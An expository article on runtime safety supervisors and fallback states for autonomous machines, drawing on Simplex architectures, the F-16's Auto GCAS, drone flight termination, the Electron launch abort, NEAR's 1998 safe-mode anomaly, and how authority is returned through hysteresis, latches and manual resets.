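The Black-Box Simplex architecture of Mehmood and colleagues handles cases where the backup controller fails to find a safe plan. The supervisor always keeps one complete plan that it has already checked. When the mission controller proposes a command, the backup controller builds a plan that starts with that command and ends in a state the system can safely stay in forever, such as standing still. If the new plan passes the check, it replaces the old one. If it fails or the check takes too long, the system carries out the next step of the old plan. The backup controller can therefore be an unverified neural network.

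Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe if it starts with a safe plan and the supervisor accepts only safe ones. They point out that a supervisor that rejected every command would also satisfy this theorem. A second theorem rules out false stops. The mission controller keeps control at every step if it proposes only recoverable commands, the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the supervisor accepts every safe plan. These assumptions are much stronger than those of the first theorem, and real systems can only approach the perfect backup and perfect check they require.

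In one simulation, 12 robots started around a circle and crossed to the opposite side. The supervisor rejected 10 commands, and every robot arrived without a collision. The closest pair came within 1.724 units of each other, and the minimum allowed distance was 1.7.

Black-Box Simplex was also tested in simulations of groups of F-16s flying toward one another. It was compared with an existing collision avoidance system that had been compressed into neural networks and adapted from pairs of aircraft to larger groups. With three aircraft, the existing system let two of them pass 175 feet apart, well inside the 500 feet that defines a near collision. With four, it kept them at least 5,342 feet apart by turning them far off course. Black-Box Simplex, with its limit set at 1,500 feet, kept the three aircraft 1,602 feet apart and the four aircraft 1,600 feet apart, while changing their routes much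 less. Checking each plan directly therefore prevented both the near collision and the unnecessarily large detours.

With fifteen aircraft, the smallest separation was 1,500.5 feet, six inches above the 1,500-foot limit. That margin is acceptable only because the supervisor's model and the simulated aircraft were identical. Outside a simulation, the protection would have to come from the limit itself, which is three times the near-collision distance.

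To measure how often the backup was needed, Phan and colleagues ran their rover from 10,000 random starting points in a field of obstacles. The backup took over in only 456 runs, or 4.6%. It was in control for 70,974 time steps in total, an average of 156 per affected run. That is longer than the average length of a whole run, about 139 steps, when the mission controller drove alone in a separate test.

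The Neural Simplex design uses that time to retrain the mission controller. Before retraining, the controller reached the target from 865 of 1,000 starting points and would have triggered the supervisor from 100. After retraining, it reached the target from 970 and would have triggered the supervisor from 8. Partway through retraining, triggers had fallen to 43, but the number of runs in which the rover wandered until time ran out had risen from 35 to 50, so counting only triggers would have overstated the progress.

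A supervisor that corrects a mission controller's errors during training without penalizing them can produce a controller that constantly needs correcting. In a separate experiment, Phan and colleagues trained neural networks to balance a simulated pendulum. When the supervisor replaced each unrecoverable action with a safe one and the network learned from the replacement, the trained network proposed unrecoverable actions in all 1,000 test runs. When the network was instead penalized for its own unrecoverable actions, it proposed none in testing.

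Jäger and colleagues calculated a separate recoverable set for each narrow range of path curvature for a sidewalk delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its planned path. While the robot drives, the supervisor combines only the sets that apply to the path ahead. A single set for every kind of bend would have to exclude any state that is unrecoverable on even one of them, so the backup would take over too early. The researchers also gave the supervisor two backup controllers, a slower one that can recover from more states and a faster one that recovers sooner.

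In 1,000 simulated runs per arrangement, the researchers made the robot steer the wrong way and recorded how far it had strayed when the backup took over. The average was 0.41 m with the slower backup, 0.39 m with the faster one and 0.44 m with both. No run went beyond 1 m. Using both backups gave a real but small gain, letting the robot go about 3 cm further before takeover than the slower backup alone.

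The model's errors mattered much more on the real robot than in the simulation, where looking one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough. The real robot did not respond exactly as the equations predicted, so the supervisor had to look further ahead and switch sooner. The table adds up the results for all three arrangements on circular paths of three curvatures.

| Look-ahead | Backup interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
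|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

With a look-ahead of 0.75 seconds, the robot was safe in every test but never used the outer third of its allowed space. The number of interventions in these tests is a poor measure of false stops, because the researchers injected faults at random. In a later test, closer to ordinary use, a neural network drove the robot along an urban track with the look-ahead set to 0.6 seconds. The backup stepped in about once per run over three runs, for roughly a second each time, and the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path.

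The look-ahead is a safety margin that the researchers found by trial, and it covers everything missing from the equations, such as wheel slip. Jäger and colleagues suggest adding those effects to the model so that a proof can justify the margin. If they succeed, the supervisor could act later without becoming less safe.

### Auto GCAS

Auto GCAS, the system that ended the F-16's dive over Arizona, has used these ideas in fighter aircraft since 2014. It continually simulates its one backup maneuver instead of relying on a recoverable set computed in advance. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* explains its three requirements, which are ranked by priority. The first is to do no harm, which means the system must not cause a loss of controlled flight, exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, or endanger either. The second is to avoid interfering, which means it must let the pilot fly low, fire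 at ground targets, maneuver in combat and keep close formation. The third is to prevent collisions.

When the requirements conflict, their order of priority determines which one applies. According to Hobbs and colleagues, Auto GCAS must not start a recovery during landing or aerial refueling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when its nose is too high relative to the airflow. It must also stay inactive if a subsystem it depends on has failed. The designers accepted that the system might miss a real hazard in these situations, because a sudden pull-up could itself cause an accident. The pilot can also interrupt a recovery or turn the system off.

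To decide how late the system should act, engineers needed to know when a pilot would act. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. The engineers measured the "time available", the number of seconds the pilot could still have waited before the recovery would just scrape the ground. From the results, they decided that an automatic recovery counts as nuisance-free if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds available.

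A nuisance activation is an intervention that the operator finds unnecessary. It can be dangerous near the ground or in formation, and the designers were also concerned about how pilots would react. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. They would then have no protection if they lost consciousness.

For example, suppose a supervisor prevents 98% of crashes when it is on, and a more cautious setting would raise that to 99.5%. If the extra false alarms lead 5% of pilots to turn it off, it will prevent only 94.5% of crashes across the fleet. Once more than about 1.5% of pilots turn it off, the cautious setting prevents fewer crashes than the original. This argument applies only where someone can disable the supervisor, but most systems have an operator or manager who can.

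The designers also let pilots adjust the bias. A normal mode keeps a large enough buffer above the terrain for most flying, and a minimum mode shrinks the buffer for very low flight but gives less protection. A pilot who finds the warnings intrusive on a low-level mission can therefore switch to minimum mode instead of turning everything off.

The system's record is good. Shapiro reports that flight tests ended in 2010 after 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those tests were independent and typical of real emergencies, the true failure rate is very probably below 0.2%. The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014. According to Air Force Magazine, it made its first save by pulling a pilot out of a steep strafing attack at the last possible second. *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance* (Castrejon, 2023) reports that the system had saved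 13 lives and 12 aircraft by June 2023. In 2016, the Air Force had expected it to save 10 lives over the F-16's remaining service.

Calculating a success rate requires both the count of saves and the number of equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that collisions with terrain by aircraft under control account for 75% of F-16 deaths and that the system can prevent 98% of them. The 98% figure is an estimate of the system's capability and excludes cases in which a pilot has switched it off.

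The supervisor worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the program because accident data made it look unnecessary. In 2003, Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the decision and found that the study behind it had estimated the base rate poorly because it did not relate crashes to hours flown. Once he added the flying hours, it became clear that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots who reacted too late or were incapacitated, and the program resumed.

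### Hazards outside the model and faults in the sensors

A supervisor can respond only to hazards that its model includes. Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's path with a map of the ground, so it can't prevent collisions with other aircraft, and engineers had to develop a separate system for those. Combining the two systems creates new problems. Hobbs and colleagues describe a supervisor that handles the most urgent threat first and pulls the aircraft up to avoid the ground, which takes it out of its permitted airspace.

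Smaller assumptions can hide hazards too. The rover in the Neural Simplex experiments has 32 distance sensors around its edge, and its safety guarantee assumes that no obstacle sticks out more than 1 cm into the gap between two of them. This assumption held in the tests, where every obstacle was round and at least half a meter across, but a thin pole could violate it. Jäger and colleagues had to choose how much of the path their supervisor uses to estimate a bend. A long stretch smooths out sensor noise but can hide a sharp turn, while a short one reveals the turn but lets noise trigger false stops.

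A supervisor can monitor the mission controller for signs that it is near its limits. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues tested such a monitor on a small satellite, where a neural network had to point a sensor at a target and keep it away from the Sun. The monitor analyzed the network's internal activity, and its forecast of performance began to fall about 350 seconds before the satellite stopped pointing at the target. But the network had turned away to protect the sensor from the Sun, so a supervisor that stopped the system because of that forecast would have made a false stop. The monitor also scores how unfamiliar a situation is, but this flight closely resembled the training simulations, so the flight did not test whether the score can reveal a hazard that nobody had modeled.

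Faulty sensors are more dangerous because they can make the supervisor itself cause the accident. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, was cruising at 37,000 feet when its nose suddenly dropped. It dropped again less than three minutes later. The movements threw people against the ceiling and injured more than 100 of them, 12 seriously. Australia's transport safety investigators found that one of the three units that supply air data had sent bursts of false readings for the angle between the wings and the airflow. The flight control computers push the nose down when this angle gets so high that the aircraft risks a stall, and the false readings triggered this protection when there was no danger of a stall.

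The aircraft had two healthy units, and its computers compared the readings. When one reading jumped, they ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for nearly every kind of fault, but if a second false spike arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted it as real. The designers had not anticipated that pattern, so the rule for combining the readings failed despite the redundant sensors.

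Auto GCAS could make a similar mistake. Hobbs and colleagues note that if a navigation unit is faulty, the system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. To prevent this, engineers added checks that each component is still sending signals and that its readings are plausible. If a check fails, the system shuts itself off. This biases it against intervening, which makes sense because a pilot is usually awake and flying the aircraft.

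A drone over a town has no pilot to take over. If its supervisor shuts itself off when the satellite receiver becomes unreliable, the unverified mission controller keeps flying the drone without supervision, using the same unreliable position data. If the supervisor intervenes instead, it has to choose a maneuver that does not depend on knowing where the drone is.

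## Choosing the fallback state: stop, hold, return, terminate or carry on

A drone that has lost track of its position can't fly home or reliably hover over one spot. It may still be able to descend if a camera shows clear ground below, and it can nearly always cut its motors and release a parachute. Every fallback state requires certain working equipment and suitable surroundings, so the right choice depends on what still works after the fault and where the drone is.

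### What each fallback assumes

| Fallback | Power | Surroundings | Communications | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | Little or none | Nobody needs the space, and nothing will hit the machine | Someone must learn of the stop in order to clear it | Indefinite in a safe place |
| Safe hold | Enough to keep essential systems alive | Few hazards nearby; sunlight, for most spacecraft | Needed for release but not for survival | Days to months in deep space |
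| Loitering | Continuous propulsion | A clear, closed path | Needed for new instructions | Until fuel or battery runs low |
| Returning | Enough for the whole trip | A clear route and working navigation | None if the route is stored on board | The length of the trip |
| Landing | Enough for a controlled descent | Clear ground below | None | Seconds or minutes |
| Termination | Only enough for the trigger and any parachute | A place where a crash does tolerable harm | Needed if a person sends the command | Immediate and irreversible |
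| Reduced operation | Close to normal | Conditions that the remaining functions can handle | Sometimes needed for remote help | Until the task ends or another fault occurs |

Loitering, returning and landing use much of the same equipment as the mission, so a fault that ends the mission often rules them out too. Termination needs very little working equipment, so it is still available after the worst faults, but it is tolerable only where few people are underneath.

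One fallback can also use up the resources that another would need. Suppose the drone has 20 minutes of battery left, the flight home takes 12 minutes and the operator wants 3 minutes in reserve for landing. The drone can loiter for 5 minutes and still get home. After that it has to land wherever it is, so waiting has option value only for those 5 minutes.

A lost radio link is a common reason for entering a fallback state, but if that state ends only when an instruction arrives, it may never end. A drone that loiters after losing its link therefore needs a second rule for what to do if the link never comes back.

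### Graded responses

Many supervisors have several fallback states and try the least disruptive one first. An automated car with a damaged sensor might slow down, then pull over if the damage gets worse. Engineers call a system fail-degraded if it can keep working safely after a fault, but less well than normal. Having several fallback states lets a supervisor respond to weak evidence with less disruption to the mission.

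It also lets a machine fall back to states that require less and less knowledge. *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues, 1999) describes two such states on NEAR, the NASA probe that missed its first chance to orbit an asteroid. In Earth-safe mode, the spacecraft points its solar panels at the Sun and an antenna at Earth, so it must know where both are. If that fails, it enters Sun-safe mode, where it only has to find the Sun. It then turns around the line to the Sun once every three hours until someone on Earth picks up its signal.

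More fallback states mean more work for the engineers who verify the system. They must check each state and each transition, since a machine may have to change states halfway through a maneuver. With n states and only downward transitions, there can be up to n(n − 1)/2 transitions. A system with normal operation and two fallbacks can have 3, while one with normal operation and all seven fallbacks in the table can have 28, or 56 if it can also move back up by itself. Engineers can cut the 28 to 7 by allowing only one step down at a time, but a machine with a severe fault would then lose time passing through states that cannot help it.

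A graded supervisor must also correctly identify which functions still work. If it overestimates how well the aircraft can navigate, the aircraft will get lost trying to fly home, when a simpler supervisor would have landed it at once.

### Why a minimal risk condition may not be safe

For road vehicles, the standard term for the fallback state is the minimal risk condition. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which defines the levels of driving automation, describes it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over and may have to bring the car to this condition, while at Levels 4 and 5 the automated driving system must be able to do so without help.

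The notes to the definition allow the car to stop in its current path, leave the active lanes before stopping, or drive itself back to a depot. On the way, it may use a "limp-home mode" with limited speed or steering. A car in this mode has not yet reached a minimal risk condition because it is still moving.

*Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, broadens the purpose of the stop to reducing the risk of "a collision or other loss". Both definitions require the stop to reduce the risk, but not to the lowest level available or below any set limit.

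Suppose a car with failing sensors has a 10% chance of crashing if it drives on, 3% if it stops in its lane and 0.5% if it reaches the shoulder. Stopping in the lane fits the definition of a minimal risk condition, although it is six times as risky as reaching the shoulder. If the public would accept a crash risk of no more than 0.1%, even the shoulder is not safe enough. Stolte and colleagues therefore distinguish a minimal risk condition from a safe state, which must not pose an unreasonable risk.

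The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published a proposal to split the concept in two. The "attainable" condition is the best the car can reach with its driving system in its present state. The "expected" condition is what a working driving system should reach, given the road and the rest of the car. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane may meet both conditions, because no driving system could move the car to the shoulder. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the car may only be able to stop in the lane, but the expected condition is still a stop on the shoulder, so the driving system has failed even if it did the best it could with the damage.

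The proposal argues that Level 4 becomes circular without this distinction. If the minimal risk condition is whatever state a car can manage, a car that can only stop in its lane always achieves it, and the difference between Levels 3 and 4 disappears. The expected condition would require at least that the car stop outside the active lanes, unless the road or the rest of the car prevents it. The proposal concedes that the driving system is hard to separate from the rest of the car. A brake actuator, for instance, could belong to either.

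Such a floor is useful for judging designs, but it would be dangerous as an unconditional command to pull over. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise driverless car dragged an injured pedestrian while pulling over. The vocabulary is still developing, and SAE International's *AVSC Information Report on Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicle (ADS-DV) Stopped Conditions* (2025) classifies the ways a driverless vehicle can be stopped.

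Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, cite an earlier simulation in which a remotely driven car loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another car behind it. The researchers who ran it varied how hard the first car braked and how quickly the second driver reacted, and concluded that this fallback can be unsafe. The result depends on their assumptions about the following traffic, but it shows that braking is not safe by default.

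They also describe a case in which two fallbacks that back each other up both fail. An automated car reaches a construction site it was not designed to handle, so a remote operator guides it through. If the connection fails halfway, the operator can't stop the car properly, and the car's own system can't take over because it is outside the conditions it was designed for.

Brettin and colleagues would allow remote driving only where the car can carry out a minimal risk maneuver by itself, using a system built for that purpose. Engineers would then no longer have to prove that a mobile network never fails, which is nearly impossible. However, service would be reduced because the car could not enter some construction sites. The proposal in effect applies the idea of the recoverable set to places, since the mission controller may take the car only where the fallback still works.

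### Ending a flight on purpose

When a drone is out of control, the remaining choice may be between a crash nearby and a crash somewhere unknown. A flight termination system makes sure the drone crashes nearby, for example by cutting the motors. Guidance from the UK Civil Aviation Authority classes termination as an emergency measure rather than a contingency measure. Contingency measures, such as flying back to the planned route, are meant to save the flight, whereas termination gives it up to protect people farther away.

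European regulators build this choice into the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method for deciding which drone flights to permit. Under SORA, the drone must stay inside its operational volume, which includes some room for contingency measures. If it leaves, it should come down in the ground risk buffer around that volume. The containment requirements exist to protect the adjacent area beyond the buffer. *SORA v2.5 Main Body* (2024), from the international group of aviation regulators JARUS, moved containment ahead of the step that sets the other operational safety objectives.

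The adjacent area extends as far as the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 km and a maximum of 35 km, according to Civil Aviation Authority Norway's *Containment Calculation*. A drone with a top speed of 25 m/s could cover 4.5 km in that time, so the 5 km minimum applies. Users also enter how densely populated the area is and whether crowds of more than 40,000 or 400,000 people may gather outdoors within 1 km of the operational volume. A drone may therefore need stronger containment beside a festival than beside farmland.

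The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Containment requirements* set three levels of strictness. All three include a criterion for ending the flight when the drone leaves its operational volume. The medium and high levels add a criterion for keeping it inside the ground risk buffer. Under the authority's guidance on medium-risk drones, for example, no single failure in the drone or in an outside system that supports it may lead to flight beyond the buffer. A termination system that shared a battery or a position sensor with the autopilot could break this rule, because one fault might disable both.

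This is a strong containment bias, and it makes sense when the operator has assessed the buffer in advance. The harm from a crash there is limited and roughly known, while an escaped drone might come down anywhere within its range. But the bias moves risk from people in the adjacent area to people in the buffer, and it is hard to defend if the buffer is as crowded as the adjacent area.

Termination at the boundary also requires a reliable measure of the drone's position relative to that boundary. If the position signal is unreliable, the supervisor must either use another sensor or treat the loss of position as if the drone had already crossed the boundary. The drone that came down in Lake Zurich in January 2019 followed the second rule. A contained drone can still land hard if its parachute rope breaks, as happened in May 2019.

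### The rocket that was probably on course

Unlike a drone, a rocket on its way to orbit can't hover, circle or fly home, so safety officials can only let it continue or end the flight.

On 25 May 2017, Rocket Lab launched its first Electron rocket from New Zealand's Mahia Peninsula. Four minutes into the flight, when the rocket was at an altitude of 224 km, ground tracking equipment temporarily lost contact with it. Safety officials followed their procedures for a data loss and terminated the flight.

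In a statement published by SpaceNews, Rocket Lab said that a contractor had set up the tracking equipment without switching on forward error correction, a method of repairing damaged radio data. As a result, much of the rocket's position data was corrupted. Chief executive Peter Beck blamed "an incorrect tick box", as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Ground equipment problem marred Rocket Lab test flight in May, review says* (2017).

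Rocket Lab had an interest in blaming someone else's equipment, but it offered good evidence. Its own receivers had no similar data loss, and the problem went away when engineers replayed the raw radio recording through equipment with the correct settings. The Federal Aviation Administration, which licensed the launch, oversaw the investigation and was due to review its findings.

Other accounts agree that the fault was on the ground. *Rocket Lab finishes test flight inquiry, plans second launch later this year* (Clark, 2017) describes the cause of the premature command slightly differently, as a software programming error in ground equipment. The Space Review later repeated the explanation and noted that the Electron had 11 successful launches in a row from early 2018. That record supports the rocket's design but can't confirm Beck's claim that the first Electron would have reached orbit,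 because the termination made that impossible to test.

This was very probably a false stop, but the officials had good reason for their decision. Without position data, they could not distinguish a healthy rocket from one heading for a town, and waiting would have let a stray rocket travel farther. The weakness was in the monitor. Rocket Lab's own equipment was receiving good data at the time, and a rule that required both sources to fail before termination would have saved the flight. Such a rule would have needed safeguards, because the decision to end the company's launch would have depended partly on data from the company's own equipment.

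### What a spacecraft keeps running in safe mode

A spacecraft between planets can wait much more easily than a rocket during launch, because it coasts without using its engine and there is usually nothing nearby to hit. Its version of a safe hold is called safe mode. *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, by Pujari, Imken and Lightsey, defines safe mode as a state in which non-essential equipment is off and the spacecraft points where it can generate enough power, keep a stable temperature and receive commands. Science and planned maneuvers stop until people on the ground have found the problem.

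Pujari and colleagues analyzed a database of 240 safe-mode events on 21 interplanetary spacecraft, beginning with Galileo, which launched in 1989. They fitted statistical curves to the gaps between events and to the recovery times. The means of the fitted curves are 245 days between events and about 56 hours for recovery. The gaps vary widely, and the fitted curve implies that half are shorter than about 150 days. Nearly three-quarters of recoveries take 72 hours or less.

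Dividing the average recovery time by the average length of a full cycle suggests that a typical spacecraft spends about 1% of its time recovering. This estimate is rough because it leaves out some delays, such as the time before anyone on Earth notices the problem, and because the researchers treated events on very different missions as if they came from a single population.

Their own figure for lost operation, 3.7% to 3.9%, is a near-worst case for mission planners. They simulated a proposed Mars orbiter a million times with each of three statistical models and calculated the amount of lost time that 99.7% of the simulated missions would not exceed. Over a six-year mission, this came to between 82 and 85 days, whereas the averages would give about nine events and 21 days of recovery. The higher figure includes the wait for radio contact, which takes place only once every three days.

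Even a small loss of time can matter for a spacecraft with electric engines, which push gently for weeks or months at a time. The spacecraft gets no thrust while in safe mode, and missing certain days can delay arrival by more than the time lost. Pujari and colleagues suggest contacting the spacecraft more often and improving its ability to diagnose its own faults. More frequent contact shortens a hold without raising the supervisor's threshold for entering one.

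*A Statistical Analysis and Predictive Modeling of Safing Events for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari, 2018) found signs that the daily chance of another entry into safe mode falls with time since the last one. If so, a spacecraft is most likely to re-enter safe mode soon after leaving it. The evidence is weak, because a more flexible curve fitted to the same data did not show this pattern.

The database classifies each event by cause, such as hardware, software or operations. The published analyses do not estimate how many of the 240 events were false stops, so they measure what missions lose by entering safe mode but not how often safe mode was needed.

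### NEAR: a false stop and a faulty fallback

On 20 December 1998, the NEAR spacecraft began the largest of four burns meant to bring it into orbit around the asteroid Eros. Small thrusters fired for 200 seconds to settle the liquid in its tanks, and then the main engine ignited. The burn should have lasted 15 minutes, but the supervisor stopped it within a fraction of a second.

The supervisor checked for sideways acceleration, a sign that the engine might be pushing the spacecraft in the wrong direction. Its limit was 0.10 m/s², and the jolt when the engine started probably exceeded 0.15 m/s². The jolt was normal, and a similar one had occurred in July 1997, the only other time the engine had fired in flight, but the team had not understood its significance. Hoffman and colleagues, the board that reviewed the accident, concluded that the software should have ignored the accelerometers during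 the start, or at least used a higher limit or smoothed the readings more.

This false stop alone might have done very little harm, because the team had already prepared a backup burn for the next day. The serious damage came from an error in the fallback. NEAR used its large thrusters to control which way it pointed during a burn. At other times it used reaction wheels, spinning wheels that turn the spacecraft without burning fuel. The script for an aborted burn should have switched control back to the wheels, but that command was missing.

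The thrusters began turning the solar panels toward the Sun, which set the spacecraft rotating at about one degree per second. After 24 seconds, the script cut power to the thrusters. The wheels took over by default but could not stop the turn in time, and the panels swung past the Sun. Earth lost contact 37 seconds after the engine started. Five minutes into Earth-safe mode, with the panels still not facing the Sun, NEAR switched to Sun-safe mode.

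The spacecraft then tried to reduce its excess rotation by firing the thrusters. When the first attempt ended, the thrusters stayed powered for a few more seconds. The control system was still set to use them for pointing, so it fired them to turn the spacecraft back toward the Sun, which set it rotating again. During the second attempt, excessive thruster use triggered a rule that switched control to a backup computer, which restored the correct setting.

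In the board's simulations, the trouble ended soon after this point unless the engineers added another fault, but in flight it continued for hours. The supervisor switched computers five times, reached its limit on switches and stopped restricting how long the thrusters could fire. The thrusters fired thousands of times and used 29 kg of fuel. The battery ran so low that another protective rule turned off the data recorder, which erased the detailed record of the event.

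NEAR eventually stabilized in its lowest safe mode, and controllers regained contact after 27 hours. On 23 December it flew past Eros and took more than 1,000 pictures. A new burn on 3 January 1999 put it on course to reach the asteroid on 14 February 2000, 13 months late. It had enough fuel left for its original mission, but little or no margin.

The board ran 128 simulations and found 17 software errors but no evidence of a hardware fault. It could explain only about the first 47 minutes after the abort. It concluded that without the error in the script, the team could probably have recovered NEAR in time for one of the backup burns. So the low threshold caused the abort, but most of the 13-month delay is due to the faulty fallback.

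The 1997 version of the script had included the missing command, and nobody could say when or why it disappeared. Better testing would have found the error. Before the burn, the team had run the new scripts on its most realistic simulator, but only for a burn that succeeded. When engineers later simulated an abort, the error had disastrous effects every time.

The board also called NEAR's safe modes "overly complex", with too many logical paths and too many handovers between computers. Many timers were set to the same 300 seconds, so two parts of the system could act at almost the same moment and interfere with each other. Still, the supervisor carried out every action its designers intended and kept the battery from draining completely. NEAR's graded response had its advantages, but it was also hard to verify.

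### Maneuvers that cannot be repeated

Safe mode is a poor fallback while a spacecraft is braking into orbit. If the engine stops, the spacecraft flies past its target and may not have the fuel or opportunity to try again. Mission teams therefore change their fault protection for such maneuvers.

Under the threshold rule, the decision to abort depends on how much value an abort would lose. Suppose a spacecraft is worth 1,000 units, and an abort always saves it from the fault. If the team can repeat the burn the next day with a loss of 10 units, the supervisor should abort whenever the chance of losing the spacecraft exceeds 1%. If the burn cannot be repeated and a flyby would preserve only a tenth of that value, an abort loses 900 units and the threshold rises to 90%.

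False alarms strengthen the case for carrying on. Suppose a monitor has a 1% chance of tripping falsely during the burn, and the fault it is meant to detect has a 0.1% chance of occurring and would destroy the spacecraft. If the burn is repeatable, the expected loss is about 0.1 units with the monitor on and 1 unit with it off, so the team should leave it on. If the burn is not repeatable, the expected loss with the monitor on rises to about 10 units, while the loss with it off is still 1 unit, so the monitor does more harm than good.

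Teams can ignore a sensor when they know its readings will be misleading, as the board recommended for NEAR's accelerometers. They can raise a limit or require a warning to last longer before it triggers a response. They can also replace responses that stop the maneuver with ones that repair the fault and continue, which makes the spacecraft fail-operational during the burn. Cassini, which entered orbit around Saturn in 2004, carried a spare main engine for this reason, and its software could switch to it without waiting for commands from Earth.

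The team accepts that a real fault the disabled monitor would have caught may destroy the spacecraft when safe mode could have saved it. In the example, this happens once in 1,000 burns. The real figure is hard to know because a mission that performs a maneuver only once has no record of failures to draw on. A team that underestimates the chance of a real fault will switch off protection it needs.

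Temporary settings are risky because something has to reverse them however the maneuver ends. NEAR correctly used thrusters for pointing during the burn, but its abort script left that setting in place afterward. After the accident, engineers lowered one rotation limit during burns so that the spacecraft would recover faster from another abort, and restored the old value after each burn. The board asked for tests of aborted burns as well as successful ones, because a forgotten setting does the most damage during an abort.

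## Giving authority back: lockout, reset and proof of recovery

Suppose the delivery drone has landed in a park because its position signal became unreliable, and ten seconds later the receiver reports a good position again. The supervisor could let the drone take off at once, wait to check that the signal stays good, or keep it on the ground until a technician has examined it. If the supervisor releases the drone too early, the fault may return over the next street, but if it requires too much proof of recovery, the medicine will spoil before it is delivered.

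### Why a cleared alarm is not enough

An alarm can clear while its cause remains. For example, a loose connector may work again until the next vibration. An alarm may also clear only because the fallback is working. An overheated motor cools once the supervisor switches it off, but it will overheat again if the supervisor restarts it just because its temperature has dropped.

The losses from a wrong decision also change once the machine has stopped. Most of the 6,000-unit loss from landing over the town came from the risk of hitting someone on the way down, which has now passed. Staying on the ground loses only the delivery, worth 1,000 units, so the threshold falls from a 0.6% chance of a crash to 0.1%. At a 0.3% chance, a machine that has already landed should stay down, even though the same risk would not have justified an emergency landing.

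Just after the alarm, the probability of a real hazard was 0.98%. Suppose a real fault comes and goes, so that the detector now misses it half the time. One clean reading lowers the probability to about 0.5%, and four in a row are needed to bring it below 0.1%. That last figure holds only if the readings are independent. Four readings within a second may all be taken while a loose connector is briefly making contact, and would then provide little more evidence than one.

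### Two thresholds instead of one

Many supervisors reduce their evidence to a trust score between 0 and 1. If the mission controller loses authority below 0.7 and regains it at 0.7, a score that hovers near 0.7 will make the controller repeatedly lose and regain authority. Hysteresis prevents this by setting a higher threshold for regaining authority than for losing it. The documentation for Burak Oktenli's *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed* uses 0.6 for losing authority and 0.8 for regaining it. The table applies both rules to the same nine readings.

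| Trust score | One threshold at 0.7 | Loss below 0.6, restoration above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | Authority | Authority |
| 0.69 | None | Authority |
| 0.71 | Authority | Authority |
| 0.68 | None | Authority |
| 0.73 | Authority | Authority |
| 0.58 | None | None |
| 0.71 | Authority | None |
| 0.79 | Authority | None |
| 0.82 | Authority | Authority |

The single threshold produces six changes of authority and the pair produces two. The gap between the two thresholds has to be wide compared with the noise. Suppose the true score stays at 0.7, the supervisor takes ten independent readings a second, and the errors follow a bell curve. With one threshold, authority changes about five times a second, however small the errors are. With two thresholds and a standard deviation of 0.03, a reading falls below 0.6 about once every four minutes. With a standard deviation of 0.05, this happens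 about every four seconds, so authority again changes frequently.

Hysteresis can also cause lockout. If the score settles at 0.75 with very little noise, a machine that had authority keeps it, and one that had lost it never gets it back. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in a simulated policy with six levels of authority. Two agents in the same condition ended at levels 0 and 3 because they already held those levels when they reached it. An operator who sees only the level may mistake an old fault for a present one.

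The rover design also sets a minimum time at each level before an upgrade and allows no more than two changes of level in any ten seconds. The second limit should apply only to upgrades. If it also blocked downgrades, a supervisor that had just lowered and restored a machine's authority could not lower it again for a new fault until the ten seconds had passed.

### Latches, waiting times and manual resets

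A latched supervisor may return control to the mission controller after a minimum waiting time (the dwell time) or after a person approves it through a manual reset. A dwell time filters out brief recoveries without needing anyone's attention, but a fault that shows no symptoms for longer than the dwell time is treated as if it had been repaired. A person may be able to distinguish the two cases by finding the cause.

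The nuclear industry wrote latching into its rules decades ago. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* advises that a protective action started by hand should go to completion, as the 1971 standard IEEE 279 required. A definition from that standard, quoted by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1999), includes completing the action in the protective function. The later standard, IEEE 603, applies the rule to both automatic and manual actions and requires a deliberate operator action to return the safety system to normal.

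Emergency cooling shows why a supervisor's intervention should be latched. When pumps force water into a reactor that is losing pressure, the pressure may recover because the pumps are running. An unlatched supervisor would respond to the recovery by stopping the pumps, and the pressure would fall again.

A second rule, for factory machines, comes from the EU's Machinery Directive of 2006. Releasing an emergency stop button must not restart the machine, only make a restart possible. Someone then has to give a separate start command. The person who releases the button may not know that a colleague is still reaching into the machine, and the extra step leaves time to check. Likewise, clearing the drone's fault should only make it eligible to fly again, and a separate command should launch it.

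After a serious event, restoring operation can require an institution's review. For some reactors shut down over significant performance problems or operational events, the NRC judges whether the owner's plan for correcting the problem is adequate, approves a restart checklist and then decides whether to authorize the restart. This review requires evidence about the cause of the problem, and the fact that an alarm has stopped does not provide it.

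### Switching back in control research

Early versions of Simplex had no reverse switching, which is the automatic return of control from the backup controller to the mission controller. Phan and colleagues report that after the mission controller issued an unrecoverable command, the supervisor disabled it until someone re-enabled it by hand.

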